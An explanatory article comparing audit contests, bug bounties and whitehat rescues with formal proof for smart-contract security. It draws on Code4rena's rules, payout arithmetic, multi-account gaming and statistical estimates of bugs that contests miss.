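# Audit contests, bug bounties and whitehat rescues as security assurance, compared with formal proof

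## Why owners of smart contracts pay strangers to attack them

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets according to fixed rules. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single operator can secretly change an entry. Ethereum, whose currency is ether, is the best-known blockchain for smart contracts. The Ethereum project's *Introduction to smart contracts* compares a smart contract to a vending machine, which dispenses a snack without a clerk when someone inserts the right money and makes the right selection. People use smart contracts to lend, borrow, trade and store money. A protocol is a group of contracts that run together as one service, such as a lending market, and the word also commonly refers to the team behind them.

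Thieves attack protocols all the time, so owners pay other people to attack first. They hire firms to look for faults, run public contests with prizes, offer standing rewards, and sometimes pay a stranger who empties the protocol before a thief can. They can also pay for formal proof, in which a computer checks that a program obeys a stated rule on every input. Paid attacks and proofs miss different faults, and an owner with a limited budget has to decide how much of each to buy.

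### Why a fault costs so much

A bank that discovers a fault in its payment software can take the software offline, correct it and reverse the bad transfers, but the owner of a smart contract often can't do any of this. Attackers can usually read the code and take their time studying it, and any account on the network can call, without a password, any function that the programmer has marked as public. *Smart contract security*, another guide from the Ethereum project, adds that developers usually can't change a contract once it is live, and that stolen assets are very hard to trace and mostly can't be recovered.

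A team can partly solve this by splitting its program into a proxy contract, which keeps the balances and forwards every call, and a logic contract, which contains the rules. The team can then replace the rules by pointing the proxy at a new logic contract. But such a change often needs several people's approval, which takes time during an attack, and whoever can redirect the proxy can steal the balances. Thieves took about $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit this way in February 2025. Vora, Lei and colleagues (2026) recount in a review of the year's attacks that the thieves tampered with the web page on which Bybit's staff approved transfers, and the staff unknowingly signed an order that pointed the wallet's proxy at the thieves' code. A team can also build in an emergency stop that blocks the dangerous functions, but users then have to trust whoever controls it.

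The faults can be tiny. In November 2025 an attacker took more than $121 million from Balancer, a protocol for exchanging tokens, through a rounding error. When the program scaled an amount of tokens it always rounded down, so 17 units at a rate of about 1.058 came out as 17 instead of 17.98. Nobody would notice the difference on ordinary amounts. The attacker first reduced the pools to very small balances, where the missing fraction mattered, then repeated the same three swaps until the errors added up to most of the funds. Beets, a protocol that had copied Balancer's code, lost about $3 million to the same fault. The team behind Sonic, the blockchain Beets runs on, froze the thief's account, but the thief used a signed permission to let a second account move the tokens out.

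Flawed code is only part of the problem, and possibly the smaller part by value lost. Bybit was robbed even though its contracts worked as written. Bonuccelli's *Beyond the Audit* reports that in a sample of 135 hacks, failures of operational security (the handling of keys, devices and approvals) accounted for two-thirds of the money lost. Bonuccelli writes for Dedaub, which sells help with operational security, but the Bybit case alone shows how large such a loss can be. Reviewing a protocol's own code, or proving it correct, does little to stop a thief who has the staff's signatures.

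### One fault, step by step

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone use the program to do harm. An exploit is the act of taking advantage of that flaw, or the code that does this. The most famous smart contract vulnerability is re-entrancy.

Suppose a contract holds 10 ether, one for each of ten depositors. Its withdrawal function looks up the caller's balance, sends that amount, and then sets the balance to zero. If the caller is also a smart contract, receiving the ether can trigger code that calls the withdrawal function again before the first call has finished. The recorded balance is still 1 ether, so the contract pays a second time, and then a third. In *Ten years after Ethereum’s DAO disaster, it’s time to try again*, Sirer (2026) compares this to a cash machine that checks the balance, hands over the notes, and only then deducts the amount. Setting the balance to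 zero before sending the ether prevents this particular attack.

Faults can persist in smart contracts even after their type is well known. In July 2025 the trading protocol GMX lost about $40 million to a more elaborate form of a known fault, one that spanned several contracts. According to Vora and colleagues, the attacker interrupted one contract while it was running, used the interruption to push the price of a GMX token from $1.45 to $27, and profited from the higher price. The attacker later returned the money in exchange for a 10% reward.

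### Four ways to pay for an attack

A hypothetical lending protocol has 4,000 lines of code and a security budget of $400,000. After launch it holds $50 million of other people's money, 125 times that budget, and one bad enough fault could expose all of it.

The best time to find that fault is before launch, when fixing it only requires editing the code. Once the code is finished, the team can commission a private audit, in which a hired firm or a few named reviewers examine it for a fixed fee. The team can then hold an audit contest, which is open to many people. According to Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* (2024), the project usually publishes its contracts, and participants have a couple of weeks to submit faults and share a prize pool based on how severe and unique their findings are. Tong's *Choosing an Audit Competition* contrasts the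 two or three auditors on a traditional review with the hundreds of people a contest attracts. Tong's firm had bought a contest platform, so the comparison comes from a seller, though Tong also warns that many people who sign up never submit a valid report.

Once the protocol launches and holds money, the team can run a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for vulnerabilities reported in the live system. This suits the owner, who pays rewards only when somebody finds something, but researchers may work for nothing. The contest platform Code4rena used this risk to recruit researchers, arguing that contest code is new and so has faults to find, and that a valid report earns money even if someone else submitted the same one first.

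The last route is a whitehat rescue, which takes place when a theft is under way or about to happen. A whitehat is a person who finds or uses a vulnerability to protect the owners of the assets. In a rescue, the whitehat uses the vulnerability to move endangered funds to safety before the thief can take them. Nobody can schedule a rescue, and a rival who sees the whitehat's transaction coming may copy it and get the copy executed first, which is called front-running.

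Audit contests, bug bounties and whitehat rescues share some vocabulary. A researcher is anyone who looks for vulnerabilities for pay or reputation; platforms also use the terms warden, Watson and hunter. A finding is one distinct vulnerability, however many researchers report it. Reports that share a root cause are duplicates. Severity is a finding's grade for the harm it allows, which can be critical, high, medium or low, though some platforms don't use critical. A proof of concept is runnable code, or another repeatable demonstration, showing that a vulnerability can be exploited. Funds at risk are what an attacker could take or freeze by exploiting it.

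Strangers will look at a smart contract's code even if the team spends money on better engineers, which it should probably also do. Immunefi, a company that runs bug bounties, argues in its manifesto *A DeFi Security Standard* that nobody can choose who learns of a vulnerability in an open system. (DeFi, or decentralised finance, means financial services built on smart contracts.) The owner can, however, influence what the finder does next. Without a reward, a finder who wants money for the discovery can get it only by theft. Immunefi also uses this argument to sell its services, but it seems right for finders who would consider either stealing or accepting a reward. It is much harder to say how many such finders there are.

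The trade grew out of a 2016 theft from the DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), a crowdfunding pool on Ethereum with nearly $200 million exposed to faults in its code. Sirer, then a computer scientist at Cornell, and two colleagues began warning the public about three weeks before the attack. On 17 June, Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, told users that an attacker was draining the pool by calling its "split" function from inside itself, another case of re-entrancy. The attacker drained about $60 million, whitehats moved other endangered ether out of reach, and in July the Ethereum community took the extraordinary step of changing the ledger to undo the theft. A minority refused and kept the old version running as a separate currency. Audits became standard practice afterwards. Audit contests arrived in 2021 with Code4rena, whose typical early contest drew 5 to 12 competitors;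 by October, Code4rena's *Slingshot Finance contest* (2021) lists 18 for a three-day contest. The same year, Immunefi proposed that bounties for critical faults should grow with the possible damage, up to about 10% of the funds at risk. In May 2026 Code4rena announced that it would close, and AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena’s ‘wardens’* reported that Immunefi would take on its clients and researchers.

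### What a proof covers

Shortly after the DAO theft, Reitwiessner (2016) explained in *Formal Verification of Smart Contracts* that it is easy to test that a program does what its author wants, but hard to check that it never does anything else, because tests cover only a finite number of cases. Formal proof is meant to fill that gap. Someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. A tool called a prover then uses a model, a mathematical version of the program and its surroundings, to try to show that the program meets the specification on every input the model allows.

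Here is a small property that any contract with deposits ought to have: the balances of all users, added together, never exceed the assets held. Write B for the sum of the recorded balances and H for the ether in the contract. The property is B ≤ H, and the proof goes one call at a time:

- A new contract has B = 0 and H = 0, so the property holds at the start.
- A deposit adds the same amount to B and to H.
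- A withdrawal takes the same amount from both.
- A transfer between users moves money around inside B and changes neither total.

If no single call can break the property, then no sequence of calls can, however long. A property like this, which should hold whenever no call is in progress, is called an invariant. The qualification about calls in progress matters because, in the faulty contract with ten depositors, B briefly exceeds H during every withdrawal, after the ether has left and before the contract sets the depositor's balance to zero. The attacker's second call comes in at that moment. If the attacker withdraws twice this way, the contract ends up with 8 ether and owes 9.

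Tong carried out this proof for Wrapped Ether in *Formally Verifying the World's Most Popular Smart Contract*. The contract has 51 lines and swaps ether one for one for a more convenient token. By November 2022, it had been used in more than 125 million transactions. Tong first tried to prove the stricter claim that B and H are always equal, but the solver found a counterexample. Anyone can force ether into a contract by destroying another contract and naming the first as the recipient, which raises H without changing B. This is harmless because the contract then holds more than it owes. Tong relaxed the claim to B ≤ H, and the proof succeeded.

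Certora's *Rules*, part of the manual for a commercial prover, explains how the tool checks a contract against a rule. The prover translates both into one logical formula, which is true exactly when some permitted starting state and inputs violate the rule. A solver then searches for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, the user receives those values as a counterexample. If it establishes that there are none, the rule passes. The solver may also run out of time without an answer.

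A program can pass a prover's check and still have bugs. Certora's *Glossary* warns of vacuous passes, where a rule's assumptions exclude every possible case, so the rule holds without testing anything about the program. It also warns that some shortcuts, such as checking only a fixed number of loop iterations, can make the prover miss real bugs.

The larger limit is that the property proved, B ≤ H, is too weak to show that deposits are safe. A contract that let anybody move anybody else's balance into their own account would satisfy it, because the total would not change. So would a contract that never paid anyone back, which is why Tong separately proved that a depositor can always withdraw. Tong also did not model re-entrancy precisely, reasoning that Wrapped Ether sends money with too small an allowance of computation for the recipient to call back. That argument is reasonable for this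 contract but would be disastrous for the DAO. *Rich Specifications for Ethereum Smart Contract Verification* (2021) describes the general difficulty that smart contracts often deal with unverified and possibly hostile outside code, so a sound proof can assume much less about its surroundings than proofs in other fields can.

A proof covers every execution, including the ones nobody has thought of, but only for the properties that somebody wrote down. Paid attackers aren't limited to those properties, so one of them may notice that two functions that are harmless alone are dangerous together, or that the specification left out what users care about most. But they try only some of the possible executions, and when the reports stop, the owner cannot easily tell whether the code is sound or the researchers have moved on to better-paid work. The team with the hypothetical lending protocol has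 $400,000 to divide between proof and paid attackers, with $50 million at stake.

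## Running an audit contest: rules, scoring and payment

Suppose the team behind the hypothetical lending protocol puts $100,000 of its $400,000 security budget into an audit contest. It has to decide what code to show, what counts as a fault, and how to divide the money among people it has never met. Contest platforms sell ready-made rules for these decisions. The rules Code4rena had in force in May 2026, the month it announced its closure, are a good model. Many of them are meant to stop people from collecting money without helping the client.

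### From the scope list to the report

Before a contest starts, the client puts its code, documentation and notes in a shared repository, and lists the files in scope and the problems it already knows about. Code4rena asked for all of this two business days before the start and paid a scout $500 to check it. In most contests the code then became public.

Known issues earn nothing, so a client that forgets to list one may have to pay for it. Faults from earlier audits usually count as known, especially if the client has decided not to fix them. But if the client had confirmed a fault and should have fixed it before the contest, a judge could reward someone for finding it still there. Code4rena also ran an AI auditing tool built by its owner, the security firm Zellic, and treated everything the tool found as known. A fault inside an out-of-scope library did not count, but a contract's misuse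 of that library did.

Researchers typically had one to three weeks to submit reports. They reported each high or medium fault separately and put all their low ones in a single report. They could edit or withdraw a report for two hours, after which it was final. In contests on Solidity, the main programming language for Ethereum contracts, every high or medium report needed a proof of concept that ran in the client's own test suite, though researchers with a good record were exempt. The requirement moves work from the judge to the researcher, who knows the attack best. Code4rena defined insufficient proof as proof that leaves the judge to do more research or coding before confirming the claim.

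Contests sometimes include code that already holds money, which makes it dangerous to leave a serious fault unrepaired until the deadline. Code4rena let the client repair a high or critical fault in live code during the contest. Only researchers who had reported the fault with working code before the repair could share the prize for it, which encouraged early reporting. In return, the client agreed to repair nothing else until the contest ended, because other participants can watch a public repository and could work out where to look from a sudden change to one function.

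A judge then decides whether each report is valid, how severe the fault is, and whether the researcher has given enough evidence for it. Code4rena's judges were independent researchers who had competed in at least three contests and found at least three high-severity faults. They could judge a contest they had competed in if they gave up any award from it. The client could comment on every report, but the judge made the final decision.

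The judge also groups duplicates, which can greatly affect payouts. Code4rena treated two reports as duplicates if a reasonable fix to the root cause would stop both attacks. Suppose one researcher uses a missing check to freeze withdrawals and another uses the same missing check to steal deposits. One fix stops both, so the reports count as a single finding, graded by the severity of the theft. The researcher who showed only the freeze might get 25%, 50% or 75% of a full report's credit, at the judge's discretion.

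After the deadline, participants could usually read one another's reports, but no one could comment until the judge had made preliminary decisions. Objections were then open for 48 hours. Until January 2026 only senior researchers could object. Code4rena then opened the phase to anyone who had verified their identity, supplied tax details and reported something in that contest, though most could comment only on their own reports. Participants could not add new evidence, and they could reply to the judge only to answer a question or correct a factual error. Once the 48 hours had passed and the judge had ruled, no one could appeal. Contests on live code skipped the objections by default and kept all reports hidden from participants, because a thief could use the reports to attack the code.

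Researchers received their awards within a week of the results if their tax and identity paperwork was in order. The others had 30 days to complete it or lose the award. Code4rena typically published a report with every confirmed high and medium finding and the best of the low-severity reports. Anyone who discussed a fault publicly before the report came out could be disqualified from all future contests. The client could also buy a smaller follow-up contest, in which a few invited researchers checked the client's fixes.

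### What counts as high or medium

Code4rena graded contest findings high, medium or low and kept "critical" for bug bounties. A finding was high if assets could be stolen, lost or compromised directly, or indirectly through a valid attack path without "hand-wavy hypotheticals". Assets included data, access rights and confidential information as well as money. A finding was medium if assets were not at direct risk but the fault could affect the protocol's functions or availability. It was also medium if value could leak through a hypothetical attack with stated assumptions that depended on outside conditions. Most other findings were low, such as code that departed from its specification without endangering assets.

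In the hypothetical lending protocol, a function that lets a stranger withdraw other people's deposits is clearly a high-severity bug. A bug that lets someone block repayments for a day is probably medium severity, and so is one that lets them skim value only while an outside price feed lags behind the market.

Such definitions leave room for argument, so Code4rena added rulings on recurring cases. Losing a tiny amount, for example through rounding, was rated low severity. The Balancer theft also began with rounding, so the rating under this ruling depends heavily on what the researcher demonstrates. A rounding error is rated low if the researcher reports only that a fraction of a token disappears, but high if they show how to repeat the trade until the pool is nearly empty.

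Code4rena also assumed that administrators use their powers honestly and carefully. It rejected reports that depended on a reckless administrator, and it graded direct misuse of an administrator's powers as low. It graded faults that harm only careless users as low at most. These assumptions are reasonable for a code review, since administrators can make almost any protocol fail if they want to. But a contest with few findings therefore gives little evidence about whether a protocol's administrators are honest or careful.

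Unusual tokens, such as those that deduct a fee from every transfer, were out of scope unless the client listed them. USDT, a widely used dollar token, was in scope even if unlisted, despite its unusual behaviour. A lending protocol that plans to accept deposits in any token should therefore list the unusual ones, or researchers will have no reason to test them.

### Dividing the pool

Code4rena's *Awarding* sets out the scoring. If n people report the same finding, each receives:

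- for a high, 10 × 0.85^(n−1) / n shares
- for a medium, 3 × 0.85^(n−1) / n shares

Dividing by n splits a finding's shares among its reporters. The factor of 0.85 also cuts the total by 15% for each extra reporter, so a high-severity finding is worth 10 shares in total with one reporter, 8.5 with two and about 7.2 with three. The judge selects the best report of each finding for publication, and its author gets 30% more shares.

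If the hypothetical team pays the judge separately, the full $100,000 goes into the pool. In *Code4rena will run audit contests for free*, Tong describes a standard pool in which 4%, or $4,000 here, goes to the three best low-severity reports. Two bonuses, each 10% of the remaining $96,000, go to the researcher who does best on findings that few others reported and the researcher with the best overall set of valid high- and medium-severity findings. That leaves $76,800 to share.

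Suppose the contest turns up one high that a single researcher found, one high that three researchers found, and one medium that two found. With the 30% additions, these are worth 13, 7.95 and 2.93 shares. The total is 23.88, so each share pays about $3,216. The payments, to the nearest $100, are:

| Finding | Reporters | Paid in all | Selected report | Each other report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | $41,800 | $41,800 | – |
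| High | 3 | $25,600 | $10,100 | $7,700 |
| Medium | 2 | $9,400 | $5,300 | $4,100 |

The only person to report the first high-severity bug also wins the $9,600 bonus for rare findings, for a total of about $51,400, more than half the pool. If one of the three people who share the other high-severity bug also reported the medium-severity one, that person wins the second bonus. Real contests have been about as lopsided. Runtime Verification (2024), a firm that sells formal proof, reports that zkSync put $1.1 million into a Code4rena contest and that one researcher, known as xuwinnie, won more than $500,000 of it.

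Researchers earn very little for a fault that many others also report. In Code4rena's sample calculation, a $5,000 pool covers two high-severity faults. The only person to find the first receives $4,799. The remaining $201 is split among nineteen reports of the second, and the smallest payments are about $4. This is meant to encourage people to check parts of the code that others neglect. It might also tempt them to skip an obvious fault, since few people will write a runnable proof of concept for $4. But if nearly everyone skips it, whoever reports it earns a great deal, so a serious fault in a busy contest is unlikely to go unreported for this reason alone.

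The value of a share depends on how much the researchers find. If the contest turned up only one high, reported by one person, that person would receive the entire $76,800, whereas twenty such highs would pay $3,840 each. The client pays the same total in both cases, which makes contests easy to budget for, but researchers don't know how much a fault is worth until the contest ends.

### One person, several accounts

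Without the 0.85 factor, researchers could gain by reporting the same bug from several accounts. A high-severity finding would be worth 10 shares in total however many people reported it. A researcher with one rival could file from two accounts and take two thirds of those shares instead of half, and a sole finder who did the same would lose nothing. Posing as several people is known as a Sybil attack, and Code4rena named resistance to it as one of the two main aims of its scoring. Repeat reports from a single account do not earn extra shares, because the algorithm counts them as one.

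The factor deters a sole finder from filing a duplicate, since a second report cuts their total from 10 shares to 8.5, but it doesn't deter anyone with a rival. Two honest finders get 4.25 shares each. If one of them files again from another account, each of the three reports is worth 2.41 shares, so the cheat gets 4.82 and the honest rival gets only 2.41.

If m honest rivals have found the same fault, a second account multiplies the cheat's shares by 1.7 × (m + 1) / (m + 2). This multiplier is 0.85 with no rivals, 1.13 with one and 1.28 with two, and it approaches 1.7 as the number of rivals grows. The cheat therefore gains from a second account whenever at least one rival has found the fault.

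The gain in money can be larger still, because the pool is fixed and each share is worth more when there are fewer shares. In the $100,000 example, suppose one of the three people who found the second high also submits it from another account, and the judge selects someone else's report. The cheat's total payment rises from about $7,700 to about $10,500. The author of the selected report falls from $10,100 to $6,800, and the third finder from $7,700 to $5,200. People who reported other findings gain a little, so they have no reason to complain.

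Lowering the factor from 0.85 to 0.5 would ensure that a second account never brought more shares. But a high-severity finding reported by five people would then be worth 0.6 shares in all, about a fifth of a medium-severity one with a single reporter. Auditors would have little reason to write up a fault that others were likely to find, however dangerous it was.

*The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math* (Drastic Watermelon, 2025), written by a pseudonymous researcher for the security firm yAudit, analyses this weakness. It mainly studies the version with a factor of 0.9, which the rival platforms Sherlock and Cantina used. With that factor, using two to six accounts earns more than using one, provided at least one other person has found the fault. With a factor of 0.85, this holds only for two or three accounts, and the largest possible gain on a high-severity fault falls from about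 1.24 shares to about 0.72.

The cheat's main problem is not knowing how many others have found the same bug. Under the 0.9 version, a sole finder who files a high-severity bug from three accounts loses 1.9 of 10 shares. Drastic Watermelon points out that judging during the contest can solve this problem for the cheat. Judges who sort reports as they arrive save time at the end, but their feedback may tell a researcher that a report is a duplicate. The cheat files every finding once, waits for the feedback, and then files more copies of only the findings that others have also made. In the example given, a high-severity bug has three reports, one of them the cheat's, and each report earns 2.7 shares. Filing two more copies raises the cheat's total to 3.94. Under Code4rena's formula, the two extra copies raise it from 2.41 to 3.13.

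Code4rena's judges sorted reports during the submission window, but participants could read other people's reports only after the deadline, when it was too late to submit copies. A cheat could have profited only by seeing the judge's marks on their own reports before the deadline. The published rules didn't specify whether participants could see those marks early. A platform that wants early sorting can prevent this by showing the results only to the client until the window closes.

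Rules outside the formula are a stronger defence against people who enter under several accounts. Code4rena allowed one account per person, and anyone caught with more could lose the accounts and the awards. Judges could also throw out reports that looked like copies of one another. From March 2026 it required an identity check once a person's lifetime earnings reached $1,000, and it required tax details before paying anyone. These checks help because passports and tax records are harder to multiply than email addresses and chat accounts, which Drastic Watermelon notes are easy to multiply.

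Identity checks don't stop two real people from sharing a finding in private. Their combined payout is calculated the same way as that of one person with two accounts, so if a rival also reports the finding, they earn more by filing separately than as a team. Code4rena wanted its scoring to encourage teams, but for common findings the formula discourages them. Although the terms of service banned collusion, a platform can hardly tell whether two people shared a finding or noticed the same mistake independently.

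### Limits on reports, and the people who read them

An open contest with a large prize attracts a lot of bad reports, because filing one takes almost no effort and a lucky guess might earn thousands of dollars. Tong writes that judges often have hundreds or even thousands of reports to sort, and calls the job tedious and thankless. Until April 2025, Code4rena had separate validators who screened reports from people with poor records and grouped the duplicates. After that, the judge did this work.

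Code4rena's main remedy was to limit reports according to each researcher's reputation. It gave each researcher an accuracy score, the share of their high- and medium-severity reports that were valid. The score appeared only after three such reports. To count as verified, a researcher had to pass the identity check and supply tax details.

| Accuracy score | Reports per contest, unverified | Reports per contest, verified | Objections, verified |
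|---|---|---|---|
| None yet, or below 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| From 0.2 to just below 0.4 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.4 or more | 10 | No limit | No limit |

Unverified researchers could not object. The limits also make second accounts much less useful, since a new unverified account can file only one report per contest.

Submission limits mean that a client may never hear of a real fault. A verified newcomer who finds three high-severity faults has to leave one out, and the combined low-severity report also counts toward the limit. Code4rena let researchers in the top 50 at Sherlock, Cantina or Immunefi ask for higher limits in their first three contests, but talented beginners had no such option. Nobody knows how many good reports the limits kept out, because unfiled reports aren't counted.

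When calculating a researcher's accuracy score, Code4rena left out reports that a judge had downgraded from high or medium to low. The stated aim was to discourage exaggeration, but the rule seems more likely to encourage it, because a researcher could call a low-severity fault medium and keep the same score if the judge disagreed. Judges could, however, mark a report with clearly inflated severity as insufficient, which did count against its author. Code4rena expected to change how it treated downgraded reports.

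The client's developers also have to answer questions, which may come from dozens of researchers who want to know what a function should do before they call its behaviour a fault. Code4rena limited most researchers to one open question at a time and provided a bot to answer from the documentation. The developers could mute people, and could make an answer public to avoid repeating it, but a public answer might show other researchers what the one who asked was working on. In its notes for clients' engineers, Code4rena advised them to send researchers to the submission form whether or not a finding looked valid, and to leave the assessment to the judge. A small team should probably keep at least one developer free for the whole contest.

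### Choosing a pool and a field

Under the standard pool that Tong describes, the client gets 96% back if nobody finds a high- or medium-severity bug. The hypothetical team would then recover $96,000 of its $100,000 and pay only for the three best low-severity reports and the judge. Tong presents the judge's pay as a separate fee, while under Code4rena's rules it is a share of the pool. A buyer should ask which applies, because researchers have less to share if the judge is paid from the pool.

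A refund protects the client from paying heavily for a contest that finds nothing serious, but it means researchers may work for two weeks on sound code and earn nothing. They therefore have reason to prefer contests where they expect sloppy code, and a careful team might get less attention than a careless one. The refund also gives the client a financial interest in the grading. If the only serious finding is a doubtful medium, persuading the judge to call it low saves the hypothetical team $96,000. Under Code4rena's rules, the client rightly did not have the final say on severity.

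Some clients chose a tiered pool, which returned part of their money if researchers found no high-severity issues and all of it if they found no medium-severity ones either. Others guaranteed the whole pool, which according to Tong was popular around 2022. In many contests before 2025, if there were no high- or medium-severity findings, the pool went to researchers who had submitted satisfactory low-severity reports. In one of Code4rena's sample calculations for such a contest, the best of these reports earns more than $18,000. That is a lot for a list of minor problems, but it also pays for the time people spent looking for more serious ones. A guaranteed pool makes most sense for a team that thinks its code is already good and wants strong researchers to check.

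Even with a guaranteed pool, a client can't be sure that any particular person will read the code. For a time Code4rena gave a few experienced people a reason to take part by offering an extra pool for lead reviewers from Zenith, Zellic's other audit business. The leads divided this pool according to their rank and could also win ordinary prizes. In a contest with three leads, one who finished below third place lost half of the extra pay, and one who finished below sixth lost all of it. Some of the forfeited money could go to outsiders who matched or beat the best lead, and some went back to the client.

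A contest can also be limited to invited participants. Conduit, a blockchain infrastructure company, lists Immunefi's invitation-only programmes with prize pools from $10,000, open contests from $30,000, and large educational events called Attackathons from $500,000. Code4rena also ran private contests for clients that didn't want to publish their code. Limiting entry reduces the number of bad reports and questions, and it suits a check of recent repairs, where a few people who already know the code can work quickly. In a first contest, it gives up much of what the client is paying for, which is the chance that someone they wouldn't have thought to invite will find a fault.

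### The end of Code4rena

In 2025 Code4rena stopped charging clients a platform fee. Tong argued that contest software is simple and that the value comes from the community of researchers, so platforms should not charge as if they owned something rare. Zellic made its money from private audits and expected to benefit from safer clients and a supply of tested researchers to hire. Tong said the policy might change if demand outgrew Code4rena's capacity, but denied that Zellic would stop investing in the platform.

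In May 2026, Code4rena announced that it would close. By then, according to API Evangelist's company profile, *Code4rena*, it had run more than 512 audits with over 16,600 researchers, who had reported 26,898 findings, 1,607 of them high-severity. CoinEx reported that Code4rena would complete its running contests and bounties, and that Immunefi would help move the bounty programmes and their reward structures to its own platform. In the announcement that AMBCrypto quotes, Immunefi mentions only taking on bug bounty customers. Neither CoinEx, AMBCrypto nor TodayOnChain's *Immunefi to absorb Code4rena bug bounty customers after shutdown decision* gives a reason from the company, though the TodayOnChain article, which summarises a report by The Block, mentions a hard year for decentralised finance.

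## Judging what a contest result shows

When its contest ends, the team behind the hypothetical lending protocol has a list of confirmed bugs to fix, but it doesn't know how many bugs went unreported. The length of the list is a poor guide to that number. Twenty bugs could mean that the researchers were thorough or that the code was terrible, and two could mean that the code was good or that the researchers had little interest in it.

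It helps more to look at how many people found each bug. If ten people all found the same bugs, an eleventh probably wouldn't have added much. If most of the bugs had a single finder, the list would have been shorter without any one of those people, and another participant would probably have added to it.

### How much depends on one person

Consensys Diligence studied about three years of Code4rena's published reports. For each contest it computed the coverage set, the smallest group of participants who together found every reported bug. Suppose Ana found bugs 1, 2 and 3, Ben found 3 and 4, and Carla found only 1. The coverage set is Ana and Ben, because Ana also found Carla's only bug. Over that period the number of people with credited findings almost doubled, but the coverage set stayed about the same size.

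An owner can't skip the contest and hire only the coverage set, because nobody knows who belongs to it until the contest is over. The set also covers only the bugs that somebody found, so it exists even for a contest in which everyone missed the worst bug. It measures wasted effort, and an owner can't use it to judge what bugs remain in the code.

Diligence then ranked the participants with TrueSkill, a rating system that treats each contest as a match, and added them to each contest one at a time, best first. It gave nine points for a high-severity bug, three for a medium and one for anything less. The first few people brought in most of the points and later ones brought in less and less, though the decline was slower in bigger contests. Diligence tested the ranking on the same contests that produced it, so an owner picking the best people in advance would do worse than these results suggest.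 When Diligence removed the best people instead, the rest still earned a decent share of the points.

The most useful result for an owner is that when one of the ten top-ranked reviewers had findings in a contest, bugs that no one else found made up 8.9% of the contest's points on average, with a 95% interval of 7.1% to 10.8%. Suppose a contest turned up two highs and four mediums, worth 30 points, and one of these reviewers did not take part. Going by the average, that reviewer would have added about 3 points, or one more medium.

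That is probably too generous. Diligence's code left out of the average any contest in which the reviewer found nothing. The ten reviewers also owe their ranks partly to the same findings that the study counted. Diligence adds that its points don't reflect how much money a bug puts at risk, and that it did not compare contests with audits or bounties or examine the effect of a larger prize pool.

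Crowded contests still produce solo discoveries, which only one researcher reports. Sherlock calls them rare, with more than 400 researchers competing in every contest, yet its most successful researcher of 2025 made 30 in 13 contests, out of 113 valid high and medium findings. A newcomer won their first contest that year with seven high-severity findings, four of which nobody else reported. An owner choosing whom to invite would presumably have left that person out.

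The 2023 contest for zkSync is an extreme case. zkSync is a network that processes transactions away from Ethereum and then proves to Ethereum that it did so correctly. According to zkSync, its developer, Matter Labs, had already spent about $5 million on audits by leading firms. The contest, the largest Code4rena had run, lasted from 2 to 23 October and covered the system's contracts, its virtual machine and the circuits behind its proofs. The pool was $1.1 million, of which $330,000 was guaranteed. The winner, xuwinnie, found five high-severity bugs and received 46% of the pool, which Sherlock lists as $502,042. In *XuWinnie*, an interview published by Code4rena, the winner confirms that no one else found four of the five bugs, and that they read up on Rust, a programming language the contest required, only after the contest was announced. Without xuwinnie, those four bugs would have survived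 both the audits and the contest.

zkSync also held smaller contests, and the first of them looked reassuring. In the autumn of 2022, 24 people took part and found no highs and two mediums, according to Code4rena's *zkSync v2 contest Findings & Analysis Report* (2022). The following March, 19 people found one high and five mediums, as Code4rena's *zkSync Era System Contracts contest Findings & Analysis Report* (2023) records. Even after the big contest, 26 people who reviewed 10,785 lines in March 2024 found another high and four mediums, by the count in Code4rena's *zkSync Era Findings & Analysis Report* (2024). These contests covered different parts and versions of the system, so some of the later bugs may not have existed in 2022. But anyone who took the first result as a clean bill of health would have been badly wrong about the system as a whole.

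### Estimating the bugs nobody reported

Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have caught. The statistician Anne Chao derived a minimum for the number of unseen species from the numbers seen exactly once and exactly twice. Software engineers have used related methods, called capture-recapture, to compare the faults that reviewers working separately found in a code inspection and estimate how many they all missed. A contest produces the same kind of data, because the judge records how many people reported each finding.

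Write f₁ for the number of bugs with exactly one reporter and f₂ for the number with exactly two. Chao's estimate of the number with no reporter is at least

f₁² / (2 f₂)

Suppose the hypothetical lending protocol's contest finds 20 bugs, of which 8 had one reporter, 4 had two and 8 had three or more. The estimated number of missed bugs is at least 8² / (2 × 4) = 8. By this estimate, the code contained at least 28 bugs, and the contest found at most 71% of them.

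The formula is easiest to derive if all bugs are equally easy to find. Say that each bug attracts λ reporters on average and that people work independently. The numbers of bugs with zero, one and two reporters then follow the Poisson distribution, so they are in the proportions 1 : λ : λ²/2. If f₀ is the number that nobody reported:

- f₁ = λ f₀
- f₂ = λ² f₀ / 2
- so f₁² / (2 f₂) = λ² f₀² / (λ² f₀) = f₀

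In the example, λ is 1. If every bug attracted one reporter on average, fewer than two bugs should have had three or more reporters, but eight did, so some bugs must be much easier to find than others. Such differences can only raise the expected number of unseen bugs above the formula's answer (by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the estimate is a minimum. Intuitively, the obvious bugs attract plenty of reporters, so hard bugs are overrepresented among those with none.

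Luck matters a lot with numbers this small. The usual 95% interval around the estimate of 8 runs from about 2 to 38. One more report of a solo bug would have lowered the estimate to about 5, and one fewer report of a two-reporter bug would have raised it to 13.5. When no bug has exactly two reporters, the formula divides by zero. A common variant, f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)), avoids this and gives 5.6 in the example.

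The assumption that people work independently is a bigger worry. Suppose several researchers run the same AI tool, so three of the eight bugs that had one reporter now have two. Then f₁ becomes 5 and f₂ becomes 7, and the estimate falls from 8 to about 2, although the code is no safer. Researchers who share findings or file from two accounts have the same effect.

Other practices raise the estimate. Sherlock lets a team compete under one account, so two teammates who separately notice the same bug count as one reporter. Contests also pay so little for common bugs that many people may notice one and not report it. If ten people see a bug and only one reports it, the bug looks rare.

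Contests also exclude many common bugs before anyone can report them. The 2023 zkSync contest treated every bug in the best automated report as already known, according to itsmetechjay's notice posted with *Winning bot race submission*. This probably matters little, because the formula uses only bugs with one or two reporters, and most bugs that a tool can find would have had many more.

An owner can still use the estimate as a warning. If a contest turns up many high-severity bugs that only one participant reported, that is a good reason to delay the launch and pay for another review. A low estimate is much weaker evidence that few bugs remain, because participants who use the same tools can find the same bugs and miss the same others.

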